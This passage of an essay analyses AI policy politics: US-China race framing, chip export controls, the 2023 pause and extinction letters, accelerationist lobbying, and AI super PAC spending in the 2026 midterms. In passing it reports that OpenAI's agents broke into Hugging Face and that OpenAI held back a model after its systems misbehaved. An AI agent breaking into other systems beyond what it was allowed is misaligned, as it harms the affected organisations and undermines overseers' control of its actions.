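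The race framing leads to demands for speed. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts. The race framing also leads to demands for export controls, because a country can win a race by slowing its rival.

But people who believe in the race can disagree about whether to sell chips to China, because they define winning differently. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly because some officials came to think that the first country with AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Several of President Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, who was then in charge of AI policy at the White House, thought winning meant that the world would run on American technology, which was a reason to sell China chips. Anthropic favoured the controls,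 and Nvidia, which makes the chips, opposed them.

The gradualist view is just as compatible with different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to argue for resilience. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction" while his colleagues were removing regulations and promoting exports. China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The country's main AI plan pushes industries to adopt AI quickly and, Transformer reports, doesn't mention AGI.

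Advocates sometimes seem to choose their demands first and then a framing to support them. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules for training data. These two proposals have little in common except that OpenAI wanted both. One researcher in Washington told Transformer it is an open secret that attaching the word "China" to something gets it done.

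### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The statement on extinction that followed in May called reducing the risk a global priority but proposed no policy, which made it easier for company heads to sign.

No major laboratory paused, but governments did act. Late that year President Biden issued an executive order that used the computing power used to train a model as a trigger for oversight, and Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute, which studies catastrophic risks along with more immediate ones. Oldenburg and Papyshev think the institute's work on the most advanced models fits the thinking of people who fear extinction. Trump revoked the American order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden issued it.

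The letters may have helped bring about these measures, but ChatGPT had also just drawn governments' attention to AI. Some people who worried about advanced AI were already in Washington. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, worked for a national commission on AI and later in the Biden White House. The administration imposed its big export controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release and before either letter, so the letters can't have caused them.

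Some of the angriest critics of the pause letter were AI ethics researchers who also wanted to restrain AI companies. They objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded the harm the industry was already doing. *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, describes how the exchange brought wider attention to tensions between an "AI ethics" and an "AI safety" community. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes a wider split among the people issuing manifestos and statements that year. Some feared far-future dangers, some worried about deepfakes, and some had revenue in mind.

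Bristow and colleagues argue that the division into two camps is largely false, because people's views vary much more widely and there is a lot of goodwill between the communities. They want people to say publicly when they agree with the other side and to test disputed claims where possible, as Hoes and Gilardi did in their headline experiments, which found no consistent distraction.

The complaint about priorities continued in Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, which contrasts governments' taskforces for hypothetical systems with increasingly inadequate laws on labour and surveillance. Europe is a partial counterexample. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, concern about present harms informed the EU's AI Act, which became law a year after the letters, so fear of extinction had not displaced that concern there.

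### The accelerationist reply

Andreessen's manifesto, published seven months after the pause letter, treats existential risk and technology ethics as harmful ideas but contains few specific requests. The requests came through lobbying and political donations and were usually about China rather than abundance.

California's bill SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. In 2024 Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website urging Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. He may have had other reasons, but his stated objection wasn't about China, so the veto is poor evidence that the slogan worked.

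Trump's repeal of Biden's order is another uncertain case. On the day Trump signed the repeal, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and Sacks said that R1 proved the repeal right. But the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, so R1 could only have served to justify it. A few days later Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev read this order as treating regulation as an obstacle to supremacy.

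The industry also had direct access to the people making these decisions. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to the inauguration. Officials with these backgrounds might have cut AI rules even if nobody had written a manifesto.

By then talk of a race had spread beyond one party. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell also wanted to win. Sam Altman told them he favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which cites all three, argues that the arms-race framing has led the United States to sacrifice domestic regulation.

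That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a network of super PACs called Leading the Future. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised over $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that it said would help China.

### Calls for a ban and for a slower pace

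In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again, with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The proposal went further than the institute's 2023 request because it had no end date. But it was also narrower, since it applied only to a technology that did not exist yet, so companies could have kept selling everything they already had.

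No government adopted the ban. Disconnect's *Generative AI is a societal disaster* contrasts the statement's heavy press coverage with a deepfake that appeared at the same time. In the video, Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate for the Irish presidency, seemed to withdraw days before the vote. She won anyway. The video is an example of a harm that doesn't require superintelligence, though a parliament could act on both deepfakes and superintelligence.

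The next prominent call came from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. These commitments did not require either company to slow down.

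Trump was dismissive at first, saying within two days that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a New York Times report in which he declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police", is voluntary and does not commit anyone to a slower pace.

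The accord resembles Amodei's first proposal and came 17 days after his essay. But OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face that summer, many voters were worried about AI, and an election was five weeks away. Companies that expected stricter laws also had a reason to offer something voluntary first. Amodei may have supplied the idea, or just written down what the companies were already willing to accept.

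The clearest change of plan by a laboratory in these years was OpenAI's decision to hold back a model, which followed misbehaviour by its own systems rather than a letter. Arguments could still have mattered indirectly, because someone who has spent three years hearing that AI might escape control will probably see a break-in by AI agents as an early warning, while someone who hasn't may see an ordinary security failure.

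### Money and data centres in the 2026 elections

Both sides spent money on the November elections. Leading the Future wanted light national rules that would override state laws. Its main rival, Public First, was backed by Anthropic among others and wanted stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two more races undecided.

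Leading the Future's success rate of 85% is less impressive than it looks beside one of 59%, because the group gave to many candidates in safe seats. A group that backed 40 certain winners and lost seven of eight close races would also have won 41 of its 48 races.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races. The side that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs supported had lost nine of the 12 races with results by the next morning. This is stronger evidence about cryptocurrency's spending than about AI's, because the main cryptocurrency group spent $166 million of the combined $250 million.

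Leading the Future's most embarrassing loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost, and that Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

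Public First had its own failures. In June it spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, attribute his loss to Big Tech's money, which is hard to reconcile with Public First spending nearly twice as much to support him. Several Republicans Public First backed also lost in November, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

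Neither network can learn much from the November results about whether its spending works, because both mostly stayed out of the general election. Leading the Future had put $27 million into primaries, where fewer people vote and a little-known candidate has more to gain from advertising. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported shortly before the vote that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Brockman had already backed out of giving Leading the Future's network another $25 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

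Candidates who campaigned against data centres did well. Gina Hinojosa became governor-elect of Texas and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after appealing to voters' unease about the centres. Democrats in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania won with similar campaigns. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, and Stanciuc, reporting on the November sell-off, writes that voters backed limits on data centres.

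A data centre is easier to campaign against than the risk of extinction. Neighbours can see it and worry about their electricity bills, and local officials can often refuse permission to build it. A voter who wants to prevent extinction has to hope that Congress passes a law, that the law works and that China does something similar. The winning candidates seem to have understood this, since they talked about data centres, jobs and billionaires. After the vote, the Texas congressman Greg Casar did promise to protect Americans' "lives" from AI billionaires, but he put their jobs and freedom first.

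Exit polls don't separate these worries. In one, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. Voters could have given that answer because of a higher electricity bill, a lost job or a fear of extinction. In another exit poll, two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, without saying which harm they had in mind.

Even the victories of candidates known for AI laws are hard to interpret, because the laws addressed different concerns. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado both won House seats with Public First's help. Wiener wrote SB 1047, which was about catastrophic risks. Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, mainly dealt with discrimination by automated systems, which is closer to what the AI ethics researchers wanted in 2023.

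Many of these Democrats might have won without mentioning AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. Democratic candidates in the competitive Senate races also raised and spent more than their opponents, although Republican groups dominated outside spending.

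A better test would compare places that had fights over data centres with similar places that didn't. If Democrats gained six points in the first group and five in the second, the issue might have added about one point. That would be enough to decide a close race but not to explain a national landslide.

It is also too early to say what the voters will get. Some Democrats in Congress are promising subpoenas for technology executives, but Trump can veto their bills. The result was not a mandate to stop building superintelligence, because neither of the main AI networks asked for that. NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of AI.

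### Hype, self-interest and complacency

Critics accuse doomers of advertising AI companies' products, since saying that software might end the world makes it sound very good. Bristow and colleagues note that corporations can exploit such stories for profit whether or not they are true. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch.

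But marketing is at best a partial explanation for the industry's warnings about AI. If spreading fear sold AI so well, we would expect the industry's biggest political spenders to do it, yet Andreessen, one of them, ridicules the fear. Anthropic fits the marketing explanation better, because it warns about AI, prospers, and pays for campaigns for stricter rules that might hurt its rivals more than itself. Still, those rules would apply to Anthropic too, and its warnings have helped turn a president who controls federal contracts against it.

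There is better evidence that warnings of doom have contributed to the AI race. After ChatGPT appeared, some people in Washington came to believe that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance. Transformer traces these ideas partly to think tanks that received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the account more credible because it is unwelcome to the foundation.

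People worried about AI can reply that officials heard only half of the message. Rendall and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage. They conclude that America should avoid provoking a race, because it could end with the United States being overtaken, with a war, or with nobody in control of the AI. The reply is logically fair but politically weaker, because "this weapon could rule the world" is memorable, and a government that hears it may act before it hears the case for cooperation.

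Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China is not racing to build AGI. They see a government concerned mainly with economic growth, and no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The heads of several Chinese AI companies do say they want AGI, but their companies invest far less than American ones. If the Chinese government is not racing yet, American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

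The most serious accusation is that such warnings encourage violence. It gained force in March 2023, when Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He has replied that he meant states enforcing an international agreement, as they enforce others, and that attacks by individuals would be wrong and would achieve nothing. The distinction is real and fits his argument, since burning down one laboratory would not stop the others. But it may not restrain everyone who becomes convinced that a particular company is about to kill their children. Advocates can't control how every reader reacts, but whenever they warn that AI could kill people, they can also say that enforcement should be lawful and left to states.

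Optimists face a simpler accusation, that they stand to profit from the views they promote. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million to political campaigns in this election cycle, mostly to Republicans, while their firm invests in companies that would benefit from lighter rules. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival was at stake, then started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now manages more than $1.5 billion.

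These interests don't make them insincere, since someone who believes that AI will transform the economy ought to invest in it. We should be suspicious when an argument changes with the request but the conclusion stays the same. OpenAI seems to do this when it cites China to justify requests ranging from copyright exemptions to data centres. Anthropic's support for chip controls could be sincere too, but it would be more convincing if the controls hurt Anthropic rather than its Chinese competitors.

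Gradualists have less money at stake, and the usual worry about them is complacency. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment called claims of imminent superintelligence speculative and worried that they would divert resources from more certain problems. A government could take that as a reason either to prepare for those problems or to do nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor clearly want governments to prepare.

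The difficulty for gradualists is that politicians find it much easier to adopt the message "no drastic action is needed" than a long list of audits, upgrades and inspections. White House advisers who dismissed imminent AGI paired this with deregulation rather than with money to defend hospitals and power grids. We can't blame gradualists for that, because those advisers had other reasons to want fewer rules. But a gradualist who doesn't want to be called complacent should judge officials by what they spend on defences, not by whether they agree that AI is a normal technology.
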